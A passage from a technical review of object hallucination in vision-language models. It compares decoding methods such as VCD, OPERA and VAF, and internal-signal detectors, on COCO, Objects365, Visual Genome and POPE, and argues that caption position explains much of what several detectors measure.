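| AvisC | 48.0% | 10.7% | 52.3% |

With SID and ICD, the model hallucinates less and mentions slightly more of the annotated objects, so vaguer descriptions cannot explain the gains, but less randomness in decoding might. When Bendre and colleagues switched LLaVA-1.5 from sampling to greedy decoding on COCO, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell by 7.4 points, the same drop as with SID here.

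Chen and colleagues give no greedy baseline for AMBER and do not state whether the plausibility constraint was on for these results. In a separate comparison, turning the constraint on reduced hallucination on AMBER with all four methods. If it was also on for these results, VCD's unchanged score would mean that its contrast cancelled the constraint's benefit.

AvisC had the highest accuracy on Chen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions for COCO, Open Images and Objects365, but the worst hallucination scores on AMBER. They attribute this to the way each word in a description affects the words after it. Contrastive decoding changes adjectives and verbs as well as object names, and the changed words become input for the rest of the description. This doesn't happen with multiple-choice answers, which have no earlier text for the method to change.

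To test this explanation, they combined the opening of a description from one method with a continuation from another. When both the opening and the continuation came from ordinary sampling, the hallucination rate in the continuations was 21.26%. The next table shows the effect of replacing those openings with ones from each method.

| Method that wrote the opening | Rate when ordinary sampling continues | Increase in points | Increase when the method itself continues |
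|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 22.51% | +1.25 | +0.85 |
| ICD | 22.45% | +1.19 | +0.61 |
| SID | 22.50% | +1.24 | +0.19 |
| AvisC | 23.28% | +2.02 | +1.44 |

The openings can account for only a small part of the differences between methods on AMBER. AvisC's openings lead to the most hallucinations whichever method continues the text, but when ordinary sampling continues, they add only about 0.8 points more than the other openings. By comparison, AvisC's share of descriptions with a hallucination is nine points higher than SID's. SID and ICD also produce openings that increase later hallucination, yet both methods reduce hallucination overall.

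A related experiment on COCO suggests how the opening of a description can matter. Chen and colleagues took 120 images for which LLaVA-1.5 had written a first sentence without a hallucination. They had the model continue each description twice, once after adding neutral text and once after adding text about bright colours and rich detail. Neither addition named any new objects. They then cut the two continuations for each image to the same length.

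After the descriptive text, 38 of the 120 continuations contained a hallucinated object, compared with 24 after the neutral text. But the descriptive text also led the model to mention more objects, 195 instead of 135, and the share that was hallucinated hardly changed, from 23.7% to 24.1%. The neutral text may have exaggerated the difference, because its statement that the description continues without adding "new visual information" could itself discourage the model from naming objects.

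AvisC's results on AMBER look similar. The hallucinated share of mentioned objects is nearly the same as with ordinary sampling, but the model mentions about 3% more of the annotated objects. If total mentions grew in the same proportion, that alone would produce most of the rise from 46.4% to 48.0%. AvisC therefore barely changes how likely each named object is to be hallucinated, and the main puzzle is why its large benefit on multiple-choice questions disappears in free descriptions.

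Success on multiple-choice questions does not guarantee success in descriptions, and competition between words may partly explain why. In a multiple-choice question, the contrast only has to favour the right letter over four others, but in a description, an object's name competes with every other word the model could write at that point, including words that would end the sentence or change the subject.

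### THRONE on Objects365

Kaul and colleagues designed THRONE to measure hallucination in free descriptions, using any list of object categories. It replaces CHAIR's word matching with language models that read the description.

1. Ask the vision-language model to describe each image in detail.
2. For every category on the list, give the description to a text-only language model and ask whether it implies that such an object is in the image.
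3. Repeat the question with three sizes of the model FLAN-T5 and three wordings, which gives nine answers.
4. Accept the result only if all nine answers agree, and otherwise leave that category out of the score for that image.
5. Compare the accepted answers with the image's labels, and calculate precision and recall for each category before averaging over categories.

Precision is the share of reported objects that have a label. The main score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a way that gives more weight to precision:

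$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

Unlike CHAIR, this score penalizes a model that avoids errors by mentioning almost nothing. Kaul and colleagues manually checked 165 descriptions of COCO images and estimated that THRONE misjudges 4.3% of reported objects and CHAIR 8.8%. Many of THRONE's errors arise because COCO and FLAN-T5 define categories differently. For example, COCO counts a computer monitor as a TV, but FLAN-T5 does not.

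The test covered eleven models on 5,000 COCO images and 5,110 Objects365 images. The table shows six of the models, with their $F_{0.5}$ ranks among all eleven.

| Model | Precision: COCO | Precision: Objects365 | Recall: COCO | Recall: Objects365 | Rank: COCO | Rank: Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral | 84.4% | 57.8% | 64.2% | 35.9% | 1 | 1 |
| InstructBLIP | 77.2% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 33.6% | 3 | 3 |
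| MiniGPT-4 | 79.9% | 49.9% | 61.8% | 31.9% | 4 | 6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.9% | 53.9% | 56.4% | 34.3% | 9 | 2 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 66.3% | 48.2% | 68.3% | 29.0% | 10 | 10 |
| Otter-Image | 25.2% | 9.5% | 16.9% | 4.4% | 11 | 11 |

All eleven models have lower precision and recall on Objects365 than on COCO. Apart from Otter-Image, the models have a precision of 66% to 84% on COCO and 48% to 58% on Objects365. In the yes/no results, models also reported more absent objects and missed more present ones on Objects365 than on COCO.

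The size of the drop is harder to interpret because Objects365's longer list of categories makes missing and confused labels more likely, and FLAN-T5 also has a larger number of similar objects to confuse. Kaul and colleagues did their manual check on COCO images, so the 4.3% error rate may not hold for the longer list.

The ranking of models is more stable than the scores. Kaul and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two collections, excluding one model as an outlier, and conclude that a test on COCO indicates how much a model hallucinates in general. By the published $F_{0.5}$ scores, the correlation over all eleven models is about 0.70, and LLaVA-1.5 moves from ninth place to second, much more than any other model. This shift matters more than one outlier usually would because so many studies of decoding methods use LLaVA-1.5.

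These results show that hallucination in free descriptions is at least as much of a problem with a larger vocabulary. They were obtained without VCD, OPERA or the other decoding methods, so they do not show whether a method that reduces hallucination on COCO would also reduce it on Objects365.

### OPERA on Visual Genome

A language model can also judge a whole description without a list of categories. Min and colleagues generated descriptions of 200 Visual Genome images and had GPT-4o compare each sentence with people's descriptions of regions of the image. This method catches invented objects of any category, but it also counts wrong attributes and relations, so the results don't measure object hallucination alone.

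| Decoding | Hallucinated sentences: LLaVA-1.5 | Hallucinated sentences: InstructBLIP | Sentences per image: LLaVA-1.5 | Sentences per image: InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.3% | 47.4% | 5.00 | 5.14 |
| OPERA | 42.0% | 46.4% | 4.74 | 4.76 |
| VCD | 52.0% | 49.5% | 5.18 | 4.97 |
| ICD | 50.2% | 57.8% | 4.93 | 5.93 |

VCD does worse than greedy decoding on both models, as it did on COCO. ICD helped LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, where it lowered CHAIR_s from 51.5% to 45.5%, but makes it worse on Visual Genome, where it raises the share of hallucinated sentences from 43.3% to 50.2%. The CHAIR result would therefore have been misleading here, though the cause of the reversal is unclear because the images, the vocabulary and the kinds of error counted all differ.

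OPERA lowers the share of hallucinated sentences by 1.3 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.0 for InstructBLIP. With about 1,000 sentences per method, differences this small could be due to chance. OPERA's descriptions are also 5% to 7% shorter, and later sentences tend to contain more hallucinations, so the shorter length could explain part of the improvement. Min and colleagues did not test plain beam search here, although their COCO results show that it can account for some of OPERA's advantage over greedy decoding.

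In its original tests on Visual Genome, OPERA produced up to 30.4% fewer hallucinated sentences than greedy decoding, compared with equivalent reductions of about 3% and 2% in the tests by Min and colleagues. The original figure is the best result among several models, and the two evaluations used different versions of GPT-4 as the judge. Both judges relied on written annotations, so they could count a real object as a hallucination if the annotations omitted it.

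Together, these tests are weak evidence that OPERA reduces hallucination outside COCO. Both show a reduction, but the size differs, and OPERA's descriptions were shorter in both. About half of Visual Genome's photographs are also in COCO's caption dataset, so the tests depart more from COCO's vocabulary than from its images. A better test would compare OPERA with plain beam search at equal length on Objects365 or nocaps images, using a measure such as THRONE or OpenCHAIR, in which a language model checks the objects in a caption without a fixed list.

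## What attention and logit-lens signals show on COCO and Objects365

Some studies look for signs of hallucination in a vision-language model's internal computation instead of counting errors in its output. The model computes attention weights and intermediate states for every word it writes. If these differ between real and hallucinated objects, a program could use them to flag doubtful words without labels, a second model or a second run. Researchers developed most of these detectors on descriptions of COCO images, but two groups have also tested them on Objects365.

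The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a random hallucinated object above a random real one. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

### Four signals

**Internal confidence** uses the logit lens, a technique that passes an intermediate state through the model's own output layer as if it were the final state. The result is a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Nick Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied it to the visual tokens. For an object word $o$, the score is

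$$\text{IC}(o) = \max_{l,\,i}\; p^{(l)}_i(o)$$

where $p^{(l)}_i(o)$ is the probability of $o$ read from visual token $i$ at layer $l$. If any patch of the image gives "bench" a high probability at any layer, a bench is probably there. A low maximum suggests that nothing in the image supports the word.

**The summed visual attention ratio** measures how much attention the object word pays to the image. Zhangqi Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, add up the word's attention weights over all $N$ visual tokens, average over the $H$ attention heads, and sum over layers 5 to 18:

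$$\text{SVAR}(o) = \sum_{l=5}^{18} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega^{(l,h)}_{o,i}$$

Here $\omega^{(l,h)}_{o,i}$ is the weight from the object word to visual token $i$. They treat low attention to the image in these layers as a sign of hallucination.

**Attention to earlier caption words**, also called the Prelim Attention Score, covers the other side of the same budget. It adds up the word's attention weights over all the caption tokens before it, in one layer $l$, by default the first:

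$$\text{PAS}(o) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{earlier caption}} \omega^{(l,h)}_{o,j}$$

The reasoning is that a word with more attention on the text has less on the image, so a high score suggests hallucination.

**GLSim** compares the model's internal state at the object word with its states elsewhere. Park and Li (2025), in *GLSIM*, combine a global similarity, which measures how well the object fits the scene, with a local one, which measures whether some region looks like it:

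$$\text{GLSim}(o) = w\,\cos(g, t_o) + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in I(o)} \cos(v_i, t_o)$$

The vector $t_o$ is the state at the object word, $g$ is the state at the last token of the prompt, and $v_i$ is the state of a visual token. The set $I(o)$ contains the $K$ visual tokens to which the logit lens assigns the highest probability of $o$. For LLaVA-1.5, $K = 32$ of the 576 visual tokens and $w = 0.6$.

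Park and Li give two examples of why they use both global and local similarity. In a birthday scene without a table, "dining table" had high global similarity because tables suit parties, but low local similarity. In a picture of a motorcycle, "handbag" had high local similarity because of the leather seat, but the word did not fit the scene. On COCO, the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 was 79.3% with global similarity alone, 78.8% with local similarity alone and 83.7% with both.

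Later words in a caption may get more doubtful values on both attention scores, whatever the picture shows. This is because each head's weights add up to 1, and the caption grows while the number of visual tokens stays at 576. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly and the prompt has 60 other tokens. After 20 caption tokens, the image receives 576/656, or 88%, of the attention and the caption 3%. After 200, the image receives 69% and the caption 24%. Real attention is far from even, so we would need a test to know whether this matters in practice.

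### A word's position as a baseline

A team at Princeton University ran this test in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. The team had six models describe 5,000 COCO images in detail with greedy decoding, and used CHAIR's word matching to label the first mention of each object as real or hallucinated. They left out "orange" because models mostly used it for the colour. They compared seven detectors with a blind baseline that uses only the object's position in the caption, counted in tokens. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

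| Model | Position | Visual attention | Caption attention | GLSim | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 83.4 | 81.1 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 78.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 83.2 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 82.8 | 74.8 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 88.5 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 73.9 | 79.3 | 77.1 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| InternVL2 8B | 77.0 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72.2 | 76.2 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 69.8 |
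| Average | 79.7 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 76.2 |

On average, position outperforms GLSim and internal confidence, and comes within two points of the attention scores. Two detectors that use only the model's output probabilities average 70.3% and 71.9%. A third detector, Contextual Lens, uses the highest similarity between the word's state and any visual token, and averages 73.2%.

Dividing the position by the caption's length raises the baseline to 80.5% and makes it the best detector for both LLaVA models. But this version needs the finished caption, so it could not flag a word during generation.

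Position is a weaker baseline for the three newer models. Visual attention beats it by 4 to 5.4 points on each of them, and GLSim beats it by 8 points on Gemma 4 but trails it by 9 on Qwen3-VL. Testing only LLaVA-1.5, as much of this literature does, would overstate how informative position is for other models.

Objects named later in a description are hallucinated more often, for two plausible reasons. The model may infer new objects from those it has already named, as OPERA also suggests. It may also describe large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognize, later. Either explanation would make position useful for predicting hallucinations in ordinary descriptions, but not evidence about whether a particular object is in the image.

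### Removing and replacing earlier sentences

For the 13B LLaVA-1.5, the scores of four detectors (the two attention detectors, GLSim and Contextual Lens) each have a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with the object's position in the caption. Scores can correlate with position without depending on it, so the Princeton team changed the captions and recalculated the scores. They used only objects from the fifth sentence onwards, so that each had enough text before it.

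1. **Remove:** delete every complete sentence before the object. The object moves close to the start of the caption, but the information in those sentences also disappears.
2. **Replace:** exchange those sentences for neutral ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." The information disappears, but the object stays in roughly the same position.

If $D_{\text{remove}}$ and $D_{\text{replace}}$ are the resulting drops in the hallucination score, the share due to position is

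$$\frac{D_{\text{remove}} - D_{\text{replace}}}{D_{\text{remove}}}$$

For example, if the score falls by 1.00 after removal and by 0.07 after replacement, position accounts for 93% of the drop. For the 13B LLaVA-1.5, position's share of the drop was about 93% for visual attention, 98% for caption attention, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. Internal confidence did not change, because the model processes the visual tokens before the caption and later text cannot alter them.

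These percentages describe how a score changes when a word moves. A score could depend heavily on position and still contain other information, so they do not mean that 93% of a detector's accuracy comes from position. Another experiment addresses the question of accuracy by training a simple classifier on combinations of scores from COCO's training images. It measures the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the detector ranks hallucinated objects near the top of its list. Chance equals the share of objects that are hallucinated, 0.23 for the 13B LLaVA-1.5.

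| Scores in the classifier | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + both attention scores | 0.53 |
| + GLSim and Contextual Lens | 0.61 |
| + internal confidence | 0.66 |
| + output probabilities | 0.71 |

The attention scores add almost nothing to position. Internal confidence and the output probabilities still help at the end, although each is a weaker detector on its own. Ranking the detectors individually would not show this.

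The scores depend less on position in three newer models, Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, and adding the two attention scores to position improves detection substantially. Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 are newer still but show no clear trend away from the position shortcut. Position alone reaches 78.3% and 76.3% AUROC on them, at most two points below the best detector.

### A blank image and a different order

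A detector that checks words against the picture should fail without the picture. The Princeton team replaced the images with a plain grey one but kept the original captions and labels. The accuracy of internal confidence and output probabilities then fell to about chance or below, while GLSim and Contextual Lens stayed slightly above chance on most models. But on both LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, the two attention scores kept most of their accuracy, so nearly all of their success there was possible without the image.

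How much accuracy the attention signals lose without the image again depends on the model. Visual attention became much less accurate on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, as did caption attention on InternVL2. The same formula can therefore measure different things in different models.

The team also used the grey image to sort the hallucinations. If the model still predicted the hallucinated word after the same text, they counted the error as language-based. Otherwise, they counted it as image-sensitive. For the 13B LLaVA-1.5, all the internal detectors beat the output probabilities on language-based hallucinations, by 0.12 to 0.24 in area under the precision-recall curve. On image-sensitive hallucinations, the detectors had no general advantage, and the output probabilities beat some of them by up to 0.11. The image-sensitive group is less clearly defined, because a grey image is unusual input and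 may change a prediction for unrelated reasons.

In another test, the prompt asked for the smallest and least obvious objects first. Hallucinations then appeared much earlier in the 13B LLaVA-1.5's captions, and the attention scores fell to near chance, below internal confidence, GLSim and Contextual Lens. The team compared the same objects in both kinds of caption, so the drop did not come from the model naming different objects. The attention scores also lost much of their advantage on the 7B LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, but they lost less of it on the three newer models.

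This test uses only COCO images, but it shows that a finding can fail even without a change of dataset. Changing one sentence in the prompt could make a detector fail on the same photographs it was developed on. The test also explains why results from captions may not carry over to a yes/no poll, where every answer is a single word at the same position.

### The repeat on Objects365

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* repeats the main tests on 5,000 Objects365 images with the same six models. The average share of mentioned objects that count as hallucinated rises from 21.4% on COCO to 38.8% on Objects365, and Gemma 4's share rises from 15.1% to 41.3%. Hallucinations still come later than real objects in the captions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, but the difference is smaller for some models, mainly Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.

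The next table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for each of two groups of models. The first group is LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) and InstructBLIP, and the second is Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

| Signal | LLaVA and InstructBLIP: COCO | LLaVA and InstructBLIP: Objects365 | Newer models: COCO | Newer models: Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 85.0 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 58.4 |
| Visual attention | 83.7 | 72.7 | 78.8 | 67.5 |
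| Caption attention | 85.5 | 74.1 | 76.9 | 63.0 |
| GLSim | 84.2 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 67.9 |
| Internal confidence | 80.5 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 65.7 |

The seven detectors rank in a fairly similar order on COCO and Objects365, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 between their average scores. GLSim moves from third place on COCO to first on Objects365, and Contextual Lens moves from fifth to last. The detectors also depend on position and on the image about as much on Objects365 as on COCO.

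Visual attention detects hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5's captions on both COCO and Objects365, but that is not enough to show that low attention to the image is a general sign of hallucination. Position in the caption detects them about as well on both datasets, and the sentence test on COCO links most of the change in the attention score to position. A signal that depends on position can work on a second dataset if hallucinations come late there too. Objects365 has different images and vocabulary, but the prompt still asked for a detailed description, and these models still tended to put their hallucinations late.

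The results for the newer models are more favourable to the signals. Position drops to 58.4% on Objects365, not far above chance, while visual attention stays at 67.5%, so its lead over position doubles from 4.5 points on COCO to 9.1. Caption attention's lead also grows, from 2.6 to 4.6 points, and GLSim goes from level with position to 9.5 points above it. For these models, the COCO results understated how much information the signals contain beyond position, because position was a strong predictor there.

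All the detectors score lower on Objects365, but that does not have to mean that the signals are weaker. Some objects that count as hallucinated may be real ones that annotators missed. If a share $e$ of the supposed hallucinations are ordinary real objects, the measured AUROC becomes

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + 0.5\,e$$

With a true AUROC of 80% and $e = 0.3$, the measured AUROC would be 71%, a drop similar to the one in the table. Nobody appears to have measured $e$ for these captions. Missed objects are probably smaller than average and mentioned later, so they would not behave exactly like other real objects.

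For several models, the Princeton team used different layers or weights on Objects365 than on COCO, so the repeat also doesn't test detectors with fixed settings. The visual attention score for Qwen3-VL, for instance, uses layers 2 to 21 on COCO and layers 10 to 35 on Objects365. A detector that kept its COCO settings might do worse on Objects365.

### GLSim's lead on both collections

Park and Li's own tests used 5,000 images each from COCO and Objects365 and four models: the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. GLSim outperforms every other detector they tested on all four models and both datasets, but its average lead over the next-best detector is smaller on Objects365 (4.5 points) than on COCO (7.2 points).

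In their figures, the 7B LLaVA-1.5 named 14,357 real objects on Objects365, slightly fewer than the 14,910 on COCO. But it named 9,850 hallucinated objects on Objects365, more than twice the 4,121 on COCO. The hallucinated share of all named objects rose from 22% on COCO to 41% on Objects365, although missing labels may again explain part of the increase.

Park and Li did not include a position baseline. The Princeton tests repeat their comparison and add that baseline. The table shows AUROC in per cent for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

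| Signal | COCO: Park and Li's tests | COCO: Princeton tests | Objects365: Park and Li's tests | Objects365: Princeton tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLSim | 83.7 | 83.5 | 72.6 | 75.4 |
| Visual attention | 74.7 | 81.1 | 64.9 | 72.1 |
| Internal confidence | 72.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 67.0 |
| Position | – | 83.4 | – | 72.9 |

GLSim's score on COCO is almost the same in both sets of tests, but visual attention does much better in the Princeton ones. GLSim's lead over visual attention shrinks from 9.0 to 2.4 points, and its lead over position is only 0.1. On Objects365, GLSim leads position by 2.5 points. Both sets of tests used the same settings for visual attention on COCO, so something else must explain its higher score in the Princeton tests. The Princeton team excluded "orange" and matched words to tokens more strictly, which may have contributed.

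The two sets of tests also give different results for internal confidence on Objects365. In Park and Li's tests, internal confidence loses to visual attention on all four models on COCO but beats it on three of the four on Objects365. In the Princeton tests, visual attention stays ahead on Objects365 for both LLaVA models. The claim that detectors keep the same order outside COCO therefore holds better within one set of tests than across both.

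A high AUROC also does not guarantee a useful detector. Park and Li chose a threshold for GLSim on COCO and compared it with asking LLaVA-1.5 a yes/no question about each object it had mentioned. GLSim was 81.8% accurate and the follow-up questions were 79.5% accurate. But about 78% of the mentioned objects were real, so accepting every object would have been nearly as accurate. GLSim's published precision and recall imply that it caught only about 30% of the hallucinated objects at that threshold. The threshold maximized F1 for real objects, which favours accepting more objects. A stricter threshold would catch more hallucinations but also reject more real objects.

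### A layer-by-layer view of contrastive decoding

The logit lens can also show how an answer develops when a method such as VCD is running. Bendre and colleagues applied it to the 7B LLaVA-1.5 at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers a POPE question. At each layer $l$, they calculated the lead of "Yes" over "No" in the normal run and in the reference branch, and subtracted one from the other:

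$$m_l = z_l(\text{Yes}) - z_l(\text{No}), \qquad \Delta_l = m_l^{\text{normal}} - m_l^{\text{reference}}$$

Here $z_l$ is a logit read at layer $l$. With a contrast strength of 1, $\Delta_l$ at the last layer is the amount that contrastive decoding adds to the lead of "Yes". For contrastive decoding to reduce hallucination, this amount should be negative when the object is absent.

The analysis covers questions about COCO images to which the model had answered "Yes". In VCD's run, 3,453 of these answers were correct and 257 were hallucinations. The AUROC in the table is the probability that the method pushes a random hallucinated "Yes" further towards "No" than a random correct one.

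| Method | AUROC | Average shift: hallucinated "Yes" | Average shift: correct "Yes" | Hallucinations pushed further towards "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 52.3% | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 63.9% | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 69.1% | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's shift barely distinguishes hallucinations from correct answers, and its 95% confidence interval, 49% to 55%, includes chance. SID's shift does better only because it moves correct answers towards "Yes" even more strongly than wrong ones. ICD moves most hallucinations in the right direction, but its shift of −0.17 can rarely change an answer because the median lead of "Yes" in the normal run is 3.16.

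The information needed for a better correction seems to be available in much earlier layers. Bendre and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's state at each layer to predict whether the object was present. The probe reached an AUROC of 95.8% by layer 8. VCD's average shift on hallucinated answers stays close to zero through layer 12, peaks at +17.88 at layer 19 and falls to +3.32 by the output.

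The shift may miss this information because the reference branch also contains it. A probe on that branch still predicts whether the object is present, with an AUROC of 77.7% for VCD, 79.9% for SID and 94.0% for ICD. The figure is highest for ICD because ICD leaves the image intact. Subtracting two runs that contain similar information about the object removes much of that information.

A result near chance could also mean that the test is too insensitive. To check this, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift that pushes towards "No" when the probe classifies the object as absent. This shift scored 88.5% on the same test. They also added small amounts of useful shift to VCD's own and found that the test could detect an amount 1/24 the size of VCD's average shift. An insensitive test is therefore unlikely to explain the near-chance result.

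Some of the supporting evidence is less certain:

- They pooled POPE's three settings, which repeat the same questions about present objects. The probe may therefore have trained on exact copies of its test questions, since they do not say that they kept the copies together. This could inflate the 95.8%.
- They report that whether an answer is a hallucination explains less than 1% of the variation in VCD's shift and less than 3% for ICD and SID. Only 7% of the "Yes" answers are hallucinations, so this share would be small even for a good signal. If the shifts followed two normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 80% would correspond to only about 8%.
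- The comparison leaves out questions that the model answered "No", although the constant-shift test described earlier does cover them.

A late peak also doesn't prove that the correction was uninformed. Bendre and colleagues point out that a change at layer 19 can still reach the output and could in principle use information from earlier layers. The comparison between hallucinated and correct answers is the stronger evidence.

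The layer analysis covers one model and only POPE's COCO split. It explains how VCD can raise the yes rate on COCO without detecting hallucinations, but does not show that the same happens inside the model on other images. VCD's losses on A-OKVQA and GQA are consistent with this explanation. Repeating the analysis on those splits would show whether the shift is equally uninformative there, and whether ICD's and SID's somewhat better separation holds.

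### Information that the model encodes but does not use

A study of a different task gives some support to the idea that a model can contain the right information and still answer wrongly. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 images from Visual Attributes in the Wild. This dataset goes beyond COCO's labels, but its photographs come from Visual Genome, so many are probably also in COCO.

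Researchers applied the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the object's outline. For a question about a yellow car, they checked at every layer how often "yellow" ranked above the other colours, and trained a classifier on the results. A second classifier checked for evidence of the object. The best pair of classifiers had an AUROC of 95% for LLaVA-1.6 and 91% for Qwen2.5-VL.

When the models answered wrongly, the classifiers still found evidence for both the object and the correct attribute in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA-1.6 and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. Allowing for classifier errors, Veikherman and colleagues calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These bounds assume that the classifiers fail at least as often when the evidence is absent as they do when noise is added to the object in the image.

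These results concern attributes of objects that are present in the image. A hallucinated object is absent, so the model cannot encode it and would have to use the lack of evidence for it. The study therefore makes it more plausible that failing to use encoded information is a common cause of errors, but it cannot show how often this explains object hallucination, on COCO or elsewhere.

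## Changing attention and hidden states: effects beyond COCO

A model's attention can predict a hallucinated word without causing it. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, for example, low attention to the image mostly occurs late in the text. Interventions test cause more directly. Researchers change an attention weight or an internal state, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer changes.

If changing a model's attention or hidden states changes its answer, the altered part of the computation can affect the answer but may not have caused the original error. A large enough change almost anywhere in a network can change an answer, so a good experiment includes a control, such as a change of equal size elsewhere. If a mechanism found on COCO holds on other images, changing the same heads or layers should also affect answers there, moving hits and false alarms in the same direction and by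 a similar amount.

### Covering part of the image

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment of this kind in *Contrast Where It Matters*, but they changed the image rather than the attention. They asked LLaVA-1.5 POPE's adversarial questions about COCO images, covered either a chosen region or a control region of equal area, and measured how far the lead of "Yes" over "No" fell.

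For objects that were in the image, they matched each of 63 misses with a correct answer about an object of the same category and similar size. When the model had answered correctly, covering the object lowered the lead by 3.32 more than covering the control region. When it had missed the object, the difference was only 0.57, so the model had made little use of the object.

Among 136 hallucinations of absent objects with a clean control region, covering the labelled object that drew the most attention for its size in the middle layers corrected 23.5% of the answers. Covering the control region corrected 2.2%. Some hallucinations therefore come from misreading a real object, such as taking a motorcycle for a bicycle, rather than from guessing what usually appears in a scene.

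The experiment covers only COCO images and one setup, in which the model reported 453 of 1,500 absent objects as present (30%). In Yin and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding, the same model did so for about 9% in the same condition, so many of the errors that Li, Wang and colleagues studied may depend on the prompt they used.

### Amplifying attention to the image

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *ClearSight*, propose Visual Amplification Fusion (VAF), which changes attention while the model processes the question. Before the softmax turns them into weights, a head's attention values are unbounded scores, and VAF rescales some of these:

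1. Take the layers from about 8 to 15.
2. In each layer, select the half of the heads that give the image the most attention.
3. In those heads, multiply the scores from the text to the visual tokens by 1.15.
4. Multiply the scores from the text to the system prompt by 0.9.

The researchers chose the layers using 500 of POPE's COCO questions. They multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the model's loss, which estimates how much the weight affects the output. By this estimate, the flow from image to text mattered most in layers 8 to 15. This fits Bendre and colleagues' probes, which could detect an object's presence from layer 8 and the wrong "Yes" from layer 12. Tests of the strengths and of other layers also used COCO's random setting.

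As written, the formula amplifies attention only when the score is positive. A score of 4 becomes 4.6, which raises the token's weight relative to an unchanged token by a factor of about 1.8. But a score of −2 becomes −2.3, which lowers the relative weight by about a quarter. VAF therefore also makes attention more selective. In their own method, Li, Wang and colleagues add a multiple of the score's absolute value, so negative scores rise too.

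The supplement to *ClearSight* gives greedy-decoding results for all nine cells. The table shows those for the 7B LLaVA-1.5. Changes are in points, and false-alarm rates are calculated from accuracy and hit rate. The last column gives the unmodified model's accuracy as reported in Yin and colleagues' other paper, *The Mirage of Performance Gains*.

| Cell | Greedy | VAF | Change in accuracy | Change in hit rate | Change in false-alarm rate | Greedy, *Mirage* |
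|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 88.2% | 89.8% | +1.6 | +4.7 | +1.5 | 87.1% |
| COCO, popular | 86.1% | 87.5% | +1.4 | +4.7 | +1.9 | 85.8% |
| COCO, adversarial | 82.3% | 83.4% | +1.1 | −2.4 | −4.6 | 83.6% |
| A-OKVQA, random | 87.6% | 89.4% | +1.8 | −1.1 | −4.7 | 88.6% |
| A-OKVQA, popular | 81.9% | 84.2% | +2.3 | −1.1 | −5.7 | 85.2% |
| A-OKVQA, adversarial | 74.3% | 77.2% | +2.9 | −1.1 | −6.9 | 78.8% |
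| GQA, random | 88.0% | 89.5% | +1.5 | −1.3 | −4.3 | 89.4% |
| GQA, popular | 79.4% | 81.8% | +2.4 | −1.3 | −6.1 | 84.0% |
| GQA, adversarial | 76.3% | 79.7% | +3.4 | −1.3 | −8.1 | 80.9% |

VAF passes a basic transfer test. Although its layers and strengths were chosen on COCO, its average gain is 1.4 points on COCO, 2.3 on A-OKVQA and 2.4 on GQA. For the 13B model, the gains are 1.5, 1.9 and 1.9 points, in the same order.

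However, VAF mostly adds "Yes" answers on COCO and removes them on A-OKVQA and GQA. COCO's adversarial setting is the exception, but its figures look wrong. All three COCO settings use the same questions about present objects, yet VAF's published hit rate is 78.9% in the adversarial setting and 86.2% in the other two. With the 13B model, both rates rise in all three COCO settings.

A constant shift towards "Yes" or "No" could not produce this pattern, because the model starts out answering "Yes" too rarely on COCO and too often in the harder settings of the other two splits, and VAF corrects both imbalances. Discrimination also improves, with $d'$ rising from 1.58 to 1.74 in GQA's adversarial setting.

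But the unmodified model already has a $d'$ of 1.77 in that cell in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. Its accuracy there is also 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than VAF's in the popular and adversarial settings of both A-OKVQA and GQA. The two papers may phrase the question differently, and *ClearSight* adds "Please just answer yes or no." VAF helps with a baseline that reports too many absent objects, but we would need to run it on the stronger baseline to know whether it helps there too.

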